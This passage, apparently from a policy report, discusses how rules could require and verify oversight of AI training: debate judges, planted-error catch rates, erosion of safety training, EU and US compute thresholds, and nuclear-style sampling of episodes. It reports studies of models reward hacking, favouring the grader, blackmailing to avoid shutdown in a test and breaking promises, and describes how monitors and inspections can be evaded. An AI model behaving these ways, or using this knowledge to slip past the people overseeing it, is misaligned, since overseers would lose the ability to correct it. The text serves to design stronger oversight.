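They thought the ability gap mattered less than two other conditions. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the coding pairing that failed, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts they reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one, because it had begun to summarise the critic instead. This is a hypothesis based on only five pairings, but an inspector can test both conditions before training starts, using tasks with known answers.

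#### Human judges

Requiring a human judge would not guarantee strong oversight, although Buhl and colleagues assume in their safety case that human judgements, or simulations of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read debates between AI models about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. The devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

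The researchers kept only debates in which a device swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a random set might show a smaller effect. The plausible range for the effect was also wide, from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and no single device had a statistically significant effect. Still, these debaters were only following instructions to use the devices. A model rewarded according to human verdicts over many thousands of debates could learn which devices worked.

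### Why a named judge goes out of date

A drafter might try to prevent weak oversight by naming an approved judge model. This is easy to check, but the requirement becomes weaker as the model in training improves. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems itself. The model it was judging began slightly below that level but soon overtook it. A report that the judge was the more capable model would have been true at the start of training and false soon afterwards. Debate still kept this judge useful, but the rule's wording would not have been the reason.

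Gupta and Joshi describe a sharper decline in a checker that worked without an answer key. The same checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

"A judge no more than one generation behind" is better, but the capability gap between generations varies. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model's capability lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the gap between earlier releases, so a judge one generation behind would have been further behind than usual.

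A requirement tied to the model in training avoids both problems. The rule could require the judge to catch a stated share of serious faults in work by the model's latest saved version, with its catch rate measured repeatedly throughout the run. Northmoor could choose any judge, but if the catch rate fell too low, it would have to replace the judge or give it more time or a better critic. At some point no available judge may be good enough, and the rule should specify whether training must then stop.

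### Planted-error tests

Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which episodes are bad. Testers usually plant bad episodes, either by inserting faults into ordinary ones or by selecting episodes in which experts have confirmed a fault, and mix them with other episodes. The catch rate is the share of these bad episodes that the overseer penalises. The test should also include sound episodes, because otherwise an overseer that penalised everything would get a perfect score.

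The test has to use the same settings as the run, including the cut-off, the number of votes and the time per judgement. In debate, it also has to include the critic as trained so far, because the judge relies on it. The developer should keep the planted episodes out of the model's updates, since training on any that the overseer approved would reinforce the fault.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a test of this kind on one key component of its system for monitoring bad behaviour during reinforcement learning. It ran the component on a set of realistic reward hacks and on data that earlier papers had used to produce emergent misalignment. The component reliably flagged all of the misalignment datasets. It also flagged about 90% of the reward hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue had they appeared in training.

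The 90% is a share of distinct hacks, not of episodes. If a hack appeared in 1,000 episodes and the monitor flagged 200, Anthropic would have enough warning to find the cause and fix it. But if a judge that supplied the reward caught only the same 200, it would approve the other 800, and the model would learn from them. A rule about oversight in training should therefore require the catch rate per episode for each kind of fault.

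Anthropic's monitor also doesn't supply the reward. The company says it doesn't train the model directly against the monitor, though it sometimes changes the training in response to what the monitor finds. The model therefore isn't rewarded for evading the monitor, the way it would be for fooling a judge that supplied the reward.

The same document shows why a list of problems found can't replace a catch rate. Anthropic checks its training tasks for loopholes before training. It found and fixed numerous faults this way, but acknowledges that it missed some and hasn't quantified how well the check works. Without planted faults, nobody knows the total number of faults, so the number found can't be converted into a catch rate.

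### Who should choose the planted cases

Anthropic chose its own test cases, which is reasonable for a company studying its own system. But under a binding rule, Northmoor would have a reason to choose easy ones. It could use crude faults from an older model, published examples the judge had already seen, or cases the judge had caught before.

The mix of obvious and subtle faults in a test can by itself change the measured catch rate substantially. If Northmoor's judge catches 98% of obvious faults and 20% of subtle ones, its catch rate is about 90% on a test with 90 obvious faults and 10 subtle ones. With 50 of each, it is 59%. A real overseer's error rate can vary this much with the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter.

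An outside inspector has less reason to pick easy cases, but may not know Northmoor's training tasks well enough to write realistic ones. An inspector could also make the test unfairly hard, or count as a fault something the developer had allowed. One of the hacks Anthropic's monitor missed was behaviour the prompt had expressly permitted, so whether it counts as a miss depends on how the tester defines a fault. The parties should settle this definition before anyone sees the results.

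Northmoor and the inspector could divide the work. Northmoor would supply a large pool of recent episodes from every risk domain, and the inspector would sample it at random and have experts look for faults. The inspector would also add cases Northmoor had never seen and keep them secret until after the test. Northmoor could challenge a label, but could not remove a case just because the judge had missed it. Once Northmoor had seen the secret cases, the inspector would need new ones, because the company could tune its judge to catch the old ones.

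With random sampling, the experts can find only the faults they recognise, and they may miss the same faults as a capable judge. Inserted faults avoid this problem because the tester knows where they are, but they may look different from faults the model learned to produce. Northmoor should therefore report separate catch rates for natural and inserted faults, and for each risk domain. If its judge caught 95% of inserted faults and 40% of natural ones, the 40% would better indicate what the model was learning.

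## Covering the training that comes afterwards

Suppose Northmoor runs debates on 98% of its episodes, with a judge that catches nearly every fault, then trains the model for four more months without a critic. Nobody has measured how much of the debates' effect would remain at release. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of safety training, mostly studies in which researchers taught small models to refuse harmful requests and then trained them on something else.

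### Evidence of erosion

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data could weaken its safeguards. Later work suggested two reasons. In 2025, Qi and colleagues reported that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so the model learns to open with a refusal and little else changes. The same year, Ji and colleagues described models as elastic because further training tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining. In their theory, each dataset pulls on the model in proportion to both the dataset's size and how far the model has moved from it. Pretraining data is far larger than safety data, so it pulls much harder.

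Newer experiments show that the kind of later training matters as well as the amount. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless instructions chosen at random. The share of attacks that got a harmful answer rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for a Qwen model and from 3.2% to 9.8% for a Llama model. The rates reached 18.4% and 15.1% when they instead used the 3,000 examples with the strongest effect on the model's weights, and 5.8% and 4.9% when they used examples with a moderate effect. The most damaging examples tended to be tasks with very short answers, which conflicted with the longer style the models had learned.

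Damage can also accumulate from one stage to the next. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples each. The model's score on a combined measure of refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Mixing 10% safety data into each stage prevented a little under half of that loss, leaving the score at 64.8. Their own method, which steers updates away from the parts of the model that matter most for safety, kept the score at 85.2.

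What safety training teaches can affect how safe a model is after further training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared a stock refusal with answers that explained why the particular request was harmful. Models learned the stock refusal within about 100 steps, as quickly as they learned an unrelated fixed sentence. Further training raised the share of test requests that a Qwen model answered harmfully from 49% to 75% when it had been taught the stock refusal, and from 29% to 59% when it had been taught the explanations. The model taught the explanations was still safer after the further training, but it had also been safer before it, and its rate rose slightly more, by 30 percentage points compared with 26.

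The decline can be sudden. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment at step 8 of 40 and then deteriorated sharply. Models that began better aligned also declined more, though this may only mean they were more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

Most of these studies used supervised fine-tuning and measured refusals, whereas Northmoor's four months are reinforcement learning and debate is meant to produce honest work. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, is closer to Northmoor's case. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability training run that included no safety training. They tested how far the model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader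 would reward.

The researchers trained two copies of each saved version of the model on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different way. The other copy read the reverse. They compared the two copies' code to see whose preference the model followed. The tendency to follow the grader grew from the early versions to the late ones, while preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

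Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern with honesty. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it couldn't finish without it. What the model had read about the grader affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one. To check their method, they also measured an open model that another group had trained to reward-hack. Its gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

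The o3 run had no earlier oversight to erode, so it shows only what unsupervised capability training can add to a model. It still matters for Northmoor because, if the debates taught the model to be honest because the judge rewarded honesty, four months with a judge that rewards something else could change its behaviour quickly.

### Evidence that early training lasts

Other experiments found effects that survived later training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Anthropic models on documents about the company's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a fictional test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They then put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. Three of them had been trained on the documents, and those three kept their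 advantage to the end.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened even earlier. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without synthetic documents in which AIs act well when the stakes are high. The documents made up about 1% of the text. Before any further training, the model trained with them chose the misaligned option on 9% of test questions, compared with 45% for the model trained without them. After both models went through the same post-training, the rates were 9% and 34% when a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

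Training a model to judge text as it goes may also make its safety last longer. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted short safety verdicts throughout the pretraining text. They tested whether a small model, trained on an artificial world of drugs and their effects, would reveal which drug causes a given harm. After harmless fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 43.2% of the time on a model whose pretraining data they had only filtered, and 2.2% of the time on one trained with the verdicts. However, they had also kept the verdicts in the first round of fine-tuning after pretraining, so the method wasn't limited to pretraining.

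In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tried to reproduce Tice and colleagues' result under conditions closer to Northmoor's. Researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On questions like those in the documents, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On tests of the models as agents, their average scores were indistinguishable.

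On nearly all of OpenAI's chat tests, alignment scores improved as the reinforcement learning went on, even as what the model had learned in the early stage faded. The copy that had read about badly behaved AIs often did as well as the one that had read about good ones. The researchers have no good explanation for this.

Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, report training that did carry over to very different situations.

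### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is what the later training rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues chose reinforcement learning tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the later stage pushed in the same direction as the documents. Tice and colleagues' post-training included safety examples and no reinforcement learning on reasoning. OpenAI's later stage rewarded correct answers and working code, and the earlier effect mostly disappeared. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to reward-hack in tasks that encourage it. Northmoor's four months of training would encourage reward hacking if its ordinary judge could be fooled.

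How closely the test resembles the training also matters. The effect that survived in OpenAI's experiment was on questions that resembled the documents, and Tice and colleagues measured their main result on questions of that type. Both findings fit Lindsey's remark. An inspector who tested Northmoor's final model only on the kind of problem it had debated in May could find the benefit intact and not notice that it was missing on every other kind.

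The content of the early stage may explain some of the rest. Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down a chance to misbehave, and average misalignment on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons, it fell to about 3%. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that explanations work better than stock refusals. Debate, however, rewards an answer for surviving criticism and doesn't directly teach the model why honesty matters.

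The quantity of early training seems less important. OpenAI used far fewer tokens than Tice and colleagues did in their main experiment, but Tice and colleagues got nearly the same result when they added only 500 million tokens of documents at the end of pretraining. The model may matter more. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour in other areas, but found a strong effect in only one open model and much weaker effects elsewhere.

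Nobody has tested whether a model trained with debate stays honest through months of unsupervised reinforcement learning. Until someone does, a developer that wants to stop using debate early should have to show that the effect lasts in its own model, because in the closest experiment it mostly didn't.

### Training a new model on an unsupervised model's answers

A stage rule can also fail if it covers only the released model, because Northmoor could train a teacher model without debate and then train the released model on the teacher's answers.

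A model trained on a teacher model's answers may also pick up the teacher's faults. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues that misalignment can pass from one model to another in this way. Reading the answers before training may not prevent this, since in Clarke and colleagues' experiment lists of numbers alone could pass on a habit of answering in German.

Training datasets that show only good behaviour can differ greatly in their effects. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, all the refusal examples showed an AI behaving properly, but the version with reasons had a much larger effect than the version without them, which did little. Their best dataset consisted of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas. Claude reviewed each answer against the constitution and rewrote it. Without this step, misalignment was 19% instead of about 1%.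 An inspector who checked only whether each example was harmless would have missed these differences.

A stage rule should therefore treat the teacher's training as an earlier stage of the released model's training. This could apply to any model that the developer both trained and deliberately used to write training data or answers.

### Adding oversight at the last minute

Northmoor could also reverse the order and run four months of ordinary training, then three weeks of debate just before release. The final weight updates would then be fully overseen, and the model would probably do well on any test that resembled a debate.

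Late training can have only superficial effects. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble its blackmail test, and the blackmail rate fell almost to zero. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Højmark and colleagues suggest that when a model mainly pursues reward, training against misbehaviour may change only its beliefs about what earns reward, so it behaves well where it expects someone to check.

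But a late stage can also be effective. Tice and colleagues compared models trained on the documents throughout pretraining with models trained on them only in a short stage at the end. After post-training, the misalignment rates were 13.2% and 15.2%, respectively, so a rule that gave no credit for late oversight would be too strict.

The inspector can look for the difference by testing the model on work unlike the final stage. The inspector could also use Zhang and colleagues' method, asking Northmoor to fine-tune a copy of the finished model briefly on harmless data and then repeating the tests. If three weeks of debate had changed the model only superficially, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning might undo the change. If the change survived, that would be some evidence that it was deeper, though it couldn't show what four more months of reinforcement learning would do.

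### What the law counts as the same model

A rule about later training has to specify when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do this for the EU AI Act, and they treat the original developer differently from everyone else.

A model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), adds that anything the original developer does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning after release, is part of that lifecycle and never creates a new model.

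A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the change is significant. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this is a case-by-case judgement, but officials will generally presume a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says only exceptional cases should reach this level. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and new data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

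Freshfields, another law firm, says that if the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for models with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25 operations. If the original model used 10^26 operations, that is a tenth of the threshold that would otherwise apply.

The Illinois Act, like California's SB 53, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its frontier model threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. But the threshold determines only which models the law covers.

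### One timeline under each rule

Suppose Northmoor follows this schedule, with all figures invented:

| Period | Training | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | Pretraining | 9 × 10^25 |
| 11 to 31 May | Reinforcement learning, every prompt debated | 0.3 × 10^25 |
| June to September | Reinforcement learning, no critic | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1 October | Release | None |
| November | Fine-tuning on customer-service examples, then an updated release | 0.05 × 10^25 |

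#### Oversight through the final weight update

If the rule requires debate until the last change to the weights, Northmoor breaks it on 1 June. To comply, it would have to extend debate from 0.3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to 2.3 × 10^25, nearly eight times as much, not counting the critic and judge. An inspector could check compliance fairly easily by comparing the coverage records with the date of the last update.

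Northmoor could hold debates only in May and the last week of September and still argue that oversight had continued "through" the final update. A coverage minimum for each stage would prevent this. In the November update, the model is copying example answers, so there is no reward for a debate to supply. A rule applied literally would ban the update or require a pointless debate, so the drafter has to say what replaces debate in that kind of training. If the safety argument depends on debate continuing while the model is in use, as Buhl and colleagues' does, the duty to hold debates would last as long as the model is in service.

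#### Re-testing after a set amount of training

A less demanding rule would let Northmoor stop debating in May but require it to re-test the model after every 0.5 × 10^25 operations of further training. That means four tests between June and September, about one a month.

SafeAnchor contains a small version of such a rule. After each stage of fine-tuning, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has dropped more than 5% below its original level, it adds about 200 steps of safety training and tests again. Guo and colleagues report that this extra training was triggered after 3 of 15 stages, mostly after training on code, and that each test took about five minutes. A realistic test of a frontier agent would take far longer.

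Each later test has to be compared with the original level. Suppose Northmoor's model works honestly on 96% of test tasks at the end of May, and on 94%, 92%, 89% and 86% at the next four monthly tests. With a 5% tolerance measured from May, the lowest acceptable score is 91.2%, so the model fails at the end of August. If each test were compared only with the one before, the model would pass all four while losing ten percentage points.

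However, tests can miss a lot. A model that has learned to follow the grader may behave well because it recognises a test, and a fault may appear only in work that the test leaves out. The sharp decline in the DeepSeek run also shows that a model can pass a test and get worse soon afterwards. Northmoor's November fine-tuning wouldn't trigger a test, since it uses only a tenth of the set amount. The rule should also require a test before every release and forbid Northmoor from fixing a failed score by training on the test.

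#### An obligation triggered by modification

A drafter might instead copy the EU's one-third test and require new debates only when later training is large enough. By the end of May, Northmoor has used 9.3 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold would be 3.1 × 10^25. The four months of training use 2 × 10^25, about 22% of the earlier total, and November's fine-tuning uses less than half a per cent. Northmoor would therefore owe no further debates, however much the model had changed.

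The Commission didn't design its test for this purpose, and the test wouldn't apply to Northmoor as the original developer. Lowering the fraction wouldn't help much either, because a compute threshold low enough to cover a final stage as short as Tice and colleagues' would cover almost every update. That stage used about a billion tokens, including repeated ordinary data, after 550 billion tokens of earlier training. It was about 0.2% of the total but still had a large effect on behaviour.

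Northmoor's total passes the American threshold of 10^26 operations in mid-July, about six weeks after the last debate. The model becomes a frontier model under the American definitions during the unsupervised stage, but this doesn't restart the debates.

It would be better to base the trigger on the kind of change, so that the duty returns whenever the developer changes what supplies the reward, adds a new kind of task or gives the model new tools. Removing the critic on 1 June would trigger the duty immediately, and the November update would trigger it if customer service was new to the model. Anthropic's experience supports including new tasks. Kutasov and colleagues trace much of Claude 4's misbehaviour in their tests to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. That training had been adequate until people began using the models as agents with tools. They warn that developers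 are now adding new kinds of reinforcement learning so quickly that nobody should assume older safety data will carry over.

| Rule | June to September | November | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate through the final update | Broken from 1 June | Broken, unless exempt | Expensive, and awkward where there is no reward |
| Re-test against the May level | Failed at the end of August | No test unless each release needs one | A model can pass without being sound |
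| One third of earlier compute | No duty | No duty | Misses small changes with large effects |
| New reward source, task or tool | Duty from 1 June | Duty if the work is new | Disputes about what counts as new |

#### Choosing between them

For the original developer, the safest default for reinforcement learning in any risk domain is to continue oversight through the final update, because the evidence that earlier oversight has a lasting benefit is weakest there. Re-testing suits smaller changes, such as the November fine-tuning, where continuing the full method would take a lot of resources or make no sense. The amount of training should be added up across changes, because ten small updates can have the same effect as one large one.

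A trigger based on the kind of change is most useful for companies that modify someone else's model. A hospital that fine-tunes Northmoor's model on medical notes can't redo the original training, but it can test whether its own changes have damaged the model's honesty. To do that, it needs Northmoor's test results from before the change, so the rule should require Northmoor to hand them over with the model.

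## Setting thresholds an inspector can check

A rule might require Northmoor to debate at least 80% of its computer-use episodes, with a capable judge, through the final weight update. Northmoor will report that it complied. An inspector can't read a million episodes to check that report, so they will read a sample. Because a sample can miss noncompliance, the rule has to specify how much the inspector may miss.

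A threshold that an inspector can check requires two numbers. The first is the smallest shortfall that matters, and the second is the detection probability, which is the chance that an inspection finds a shortfall of that size if it exists. For example, the rule might require a 95% chance of finding any fault that affects at least 1% of the debated episodes in a risk domain. An episode is faulty if Northmoor declared it as debated but did not debate it in the declared way.

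A threshold should specify both how widespread a fault the check must catch and how likely the check must be to catch it, because neither number is much use alone. Requiring inspectors to find every fault would mean checking every episode. If the rule required only 95% confidence, inspectors could check just three random episodes, which have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects 64% of the run.

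### How nuclear inspectors chose their numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. The document behind most of these inspections calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but defines neither phrase. According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a group of technical advisers worked on the problem for several years and decided that four things needed numbers: the quantity, the time, the chance of detection and the chance of a false alarm.

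The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Inspectors commonly plan for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, and they fix the false alarm probability, typically around 1%, before running any statistical test. The time allowed for detection depends on the material. In 2005 the goal was one month for ready-to-use plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

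The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

where *N* is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty to collect a significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 400 containers with half a kilogram of plutonium in each. A thief would need 16 of them. The inspector has to measure 6 containers for a 20% chance of finding an empty one, 17 for a 50% chance and 54 for a 90% chance.

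Cochran thought the official numbers were too lax. He and his colleagues had proposed cutting the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. In the example store, two empty containers would then be enough to matter, and a 90% chance of finding one would take 274 measurements. He also pointed out that the IAEA estimated that turning plutonium metal into bomb parts would take seven to ten days, yet gave its inspectors a month to notice. Limited money and resistance from member countries made actual inspections even less frequent.

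A drafter of an AI rule will face the same temptation to set the size of the shortfall by what inspectors can afford to look for. The size should come from the safety argument for the method. If the budget can't cover checks for a shortfall that small, the drafter should say so openly rather than choose a larger one.

The deadline needs a reason too. For a training run, it is the last moment when finding the fault could still change something, usually before release. It may come sooner if the developer plans to use the model to produce training data for its successor.

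### How many episodes to check

Suppose a share *f* of the episodes is faulty. A randomly chosen episode is sound with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. If the inspection must find at least one faulty episode with probability *p*, that figure can't exceed 1 − *p*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

rounded up. For a detection probability of 95%, the results are:

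| Faulty share | Faulty episodes in a million | Samples needed | Samples if the test misses half the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80,000 | 36 | 74 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 59,914 |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty episode, the number of random checks needed is about three divided by the faulty share. The length of the run hardly matters. If 1% of episodes are faulty, 299 checks are enough whether the run has one million episodes or a hundred million. The simple formula gives too high a number only in very small domains. In a domain of 200 episodes, a 1% fault is two episodes, and the IAEA's formula gives 156 checks.

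Detecting a fault with more certainty takes fewer extra samples than detecting a rarer fault. For a fault rate of 1%, raising the detection probability from 95% to 99% increases the required number of samples from 299 to 459. Detecting a fault rate of 0.1% at the same 95% probability takes about ten times as many samples as detecting a rate of 1%.

The last column allows for an imperfect test. To detect a fault, the inspector has to draw a faulty episode and then recognise it, so the formula should use *f* multiplied by the chance of recognition. This works when the misses are random. If the test always misses a certain kind of fault, no number of samples will reveal it.

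A shortfall can also be spread thinly, as it would be if Northmoor cut the weight of the judge's verdict by a tenth in every episode instead of skipping some debates. Any sample would then contain the fault, but only a precise test would detect it. The IAEA distinguishes items that are empty, missing part of their material, or missing only a little, and it divides the sample among measurements of different precision. Standard calculations often assume that all faults are the same size. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* tested that assumption for nuclear inspections and found that the effectiveness of measurements for partly emptied items was considerably more complicated. A sensible plan therefore combines many quick checks with a few precise ones.

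#### Would 100 samples have been enough?

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a real estimate to test the formula on. A technical error let Anthropic's reward depend on the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood thinks that checking 100 random examples of what the reward function received would probably have caught the error. An earlier error, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, would have been "harder to spot".

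With 100 samples and an 8% fault rate, the formula gives a 99.98% chance of drawing at least one faulty example, which supports the claim about the larger error. At a 0.01% fault rate, the chance is just under 1%, so "harder to spot" understates the difficulty.

Redwood Research attached the condition that somebody had clearly told the checker to look for exposed reasoning. A checker who recognised it only one time in ten would have had a 55% chance of finding the 8% fault.

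The 100 examples would also have to be separate random draws. Reinforcement learning episodes come from environments, the software that supplies the tasks and scoring. A coding error usually affects a whole environment. If 8% of environments were faulty and a checker read 300 episodes from ten environments, the chance of including a faulty environment would be only about 57%.

#### What a clean sample means

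An inspection of 299 random episodes has at least a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects 1% or more of episodes. If all 299 are sound, the inspector still can't conclude that there is a 95% chance that Northmoor complied, and faults that affect fewer episodes may well remain.

That is a problem when the number of bad episodes matters more than their share, as the data poisoning experiments suggest it sometimes does. If 100 bad episodes are enough to do harm, the inspector needs 29,956 samples from a million-episode run and about 300,000 from a ten-million-episode run. No person can read that many, so for faults this rare the inspector has to automate the test or have a good idea of where to look.

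### Where to draw the samples

A single sample from the whole run can miss faults in the work that matters most. Suppose 1% of the 80,000 computer-use episodes in Northmoor's run are faulty. Those faulty episodes make up 0.08% of the run's million episodes. A random sample of 299 from the full list has only a 21% chance of including one, because on average it contains just 24 computer-use episodes. Drawing all 299 from computer use raises the chance to 95%. A rule that sets a minimum for each risk domain therefore needs a separate sample from each domain. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they sort items into groups with similar characteristics, called strata, and calculate a sample size for each.

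Financial auditors often sample individual dollars from the accounts, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be chosen as a $1,000 one. The equivalent in training is to pick random tokens and check the episodes that contain them. Northmoor's computer-use episodes are ten times as long as the others, so a sample of 299 tokens would include about 139 from computer use.

The length of a part of a training run is only a rough measure of its influence. The rarer error that Redwood Research discusses fell near the end of training, where it could plausibly still have affected behaviour. Redwood suggests focusing some of the checks on especially influential parts of a run. For example, suppose 100 faulty episodes all lie within the last 10,000 of a million. A thousand samples spread evenly over the run have a 9.5% chance of finding at least one. If the inspector takes half of the samples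 from the last 10,000 episodes, the chance rises to more than 99%.

The rest of the run then gets half as many checks. For a fault that affects 0.5% of the earlier episodes, the chance of detection falls modestly, from about 99% to 92%. But every episode must keep some chance of selection, or Northmoor would know where it could cut corners without being caught. To estimate the overall share of faulty episodes, an inspector also has to correct for the heavier sampling of the final stretch. Otherwise, a cluster of faults there would look like a problem with the whole run.

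### The substitution test

Reading a record may not reveal whether the overseer had any effect. A more direct test is to vary only what the overseer should react to, or should ignore, and see whether the reward changes.

Redwood Research proposes a test of this kind for exposed reasoning. The tester picks random episodes, changes only the chain of thought, and scores them again. If training complies with a ban on rewarding the chain of thought, the reward should not change.

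If a developer is required to use debate, the judge's verdicts should affect the reward, and an inspector can test this in two steps. First, the inspector inserts a clear error into the solver's answer, which should lead the judge to reject it. Second, the inspector changes a recorded verdict from approval to rejection, which should lower the reward by the amount the declared formula implies. The second step requires only the code that calculates the reward, not a new judgement. It detects one of the easiest forms of nominal application, in which the developer runs the debates and stores the verdicts but never adds them to the reward. The first step overlaps with planted-error tests, which are still needed to measure how often the judge catches faults.

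The substituted chain of thought has to be in a valid format, because an invalid format could lower the reward for a harmless reason. If the judge reads a summary of the model's reasoning, the inspector has to produce a new summary from the altered text, or the test will miss the leak.

Random variation in the scores is a bigger problem. Suppose an AI judge's scores for the same episode vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The inspector scores the original 25 times and the altered version 25 times, and flags the episode if the averages differ by more than 0.085. About 0.27% of sound episodes will be flagged by chance, so a clean run of 299 episodes has a 55% chance of at least one false flag. If the inspector retests each flagged episode with fresh scores and counts only those flagged both times, that chance drops to about 0.2%. An episode with a real leak that moves the reward by much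 more than 0.085 will nearly always be flagged both times.

### What defeats a sample

#### An incomplete list

An inspector can sample only the episodes on the list. Northmoor could hand over an accurate record of a million debated episodes and leave out two weeks of training without a critic. The IAEA faced the same problem when undeclared nuclear material and activities were found in countries that had signed inspection agreements. In 1993 it began a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct.

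Records can also disappear by accident. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts that investigators used after the attack on Hugging Face, because software containers had reset or runs had ended early. If a tenth of Northmoor's episodes were missing, a clean sample of the rest could rule out a fault rate above 1% among them, but if all the missing episodes were faulty, the rate for the whole run could still be as high as 10.9%.

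A small gap in monitoring can also matter. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI reported missing less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the attack.

One remedy is to account for how the chips were used. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could show that its declared work leaves too few chip-hours for a forbidden training run. This works better for large runs than for small ones. If 3% of Northmoor's chip-hours remained unexplained, they could easily be enough for a short final training stage.

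*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a tighter check. The developer records cryptographic fingerprints of the model's weights before and after each update, and a verifier confirms that every update begins exactly where the previous one ended. A hidden stage would show up as a gap between two fingerprints, but an unsupervised teacher model would not, so the list has to include the teacher's training too.

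#### Samples the developer can predict

The formula doesn't apply if Northmoor picks the episodes. It also doesn't apply if the inspector picks them at random but Northmoor learns the choice before training, because Northmoor could then debate only those 299 episodes.

Requiring records to be submitted before the checks are announced solves this. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that one party carries out for another, the trainer first commits to a record of the whole run. A random draw then decides which parts a committee will re-run, and the trainer gets paid only if all of them pass. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear fuel plants. Operators submit their production data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates, when it is too late to revise the figures.

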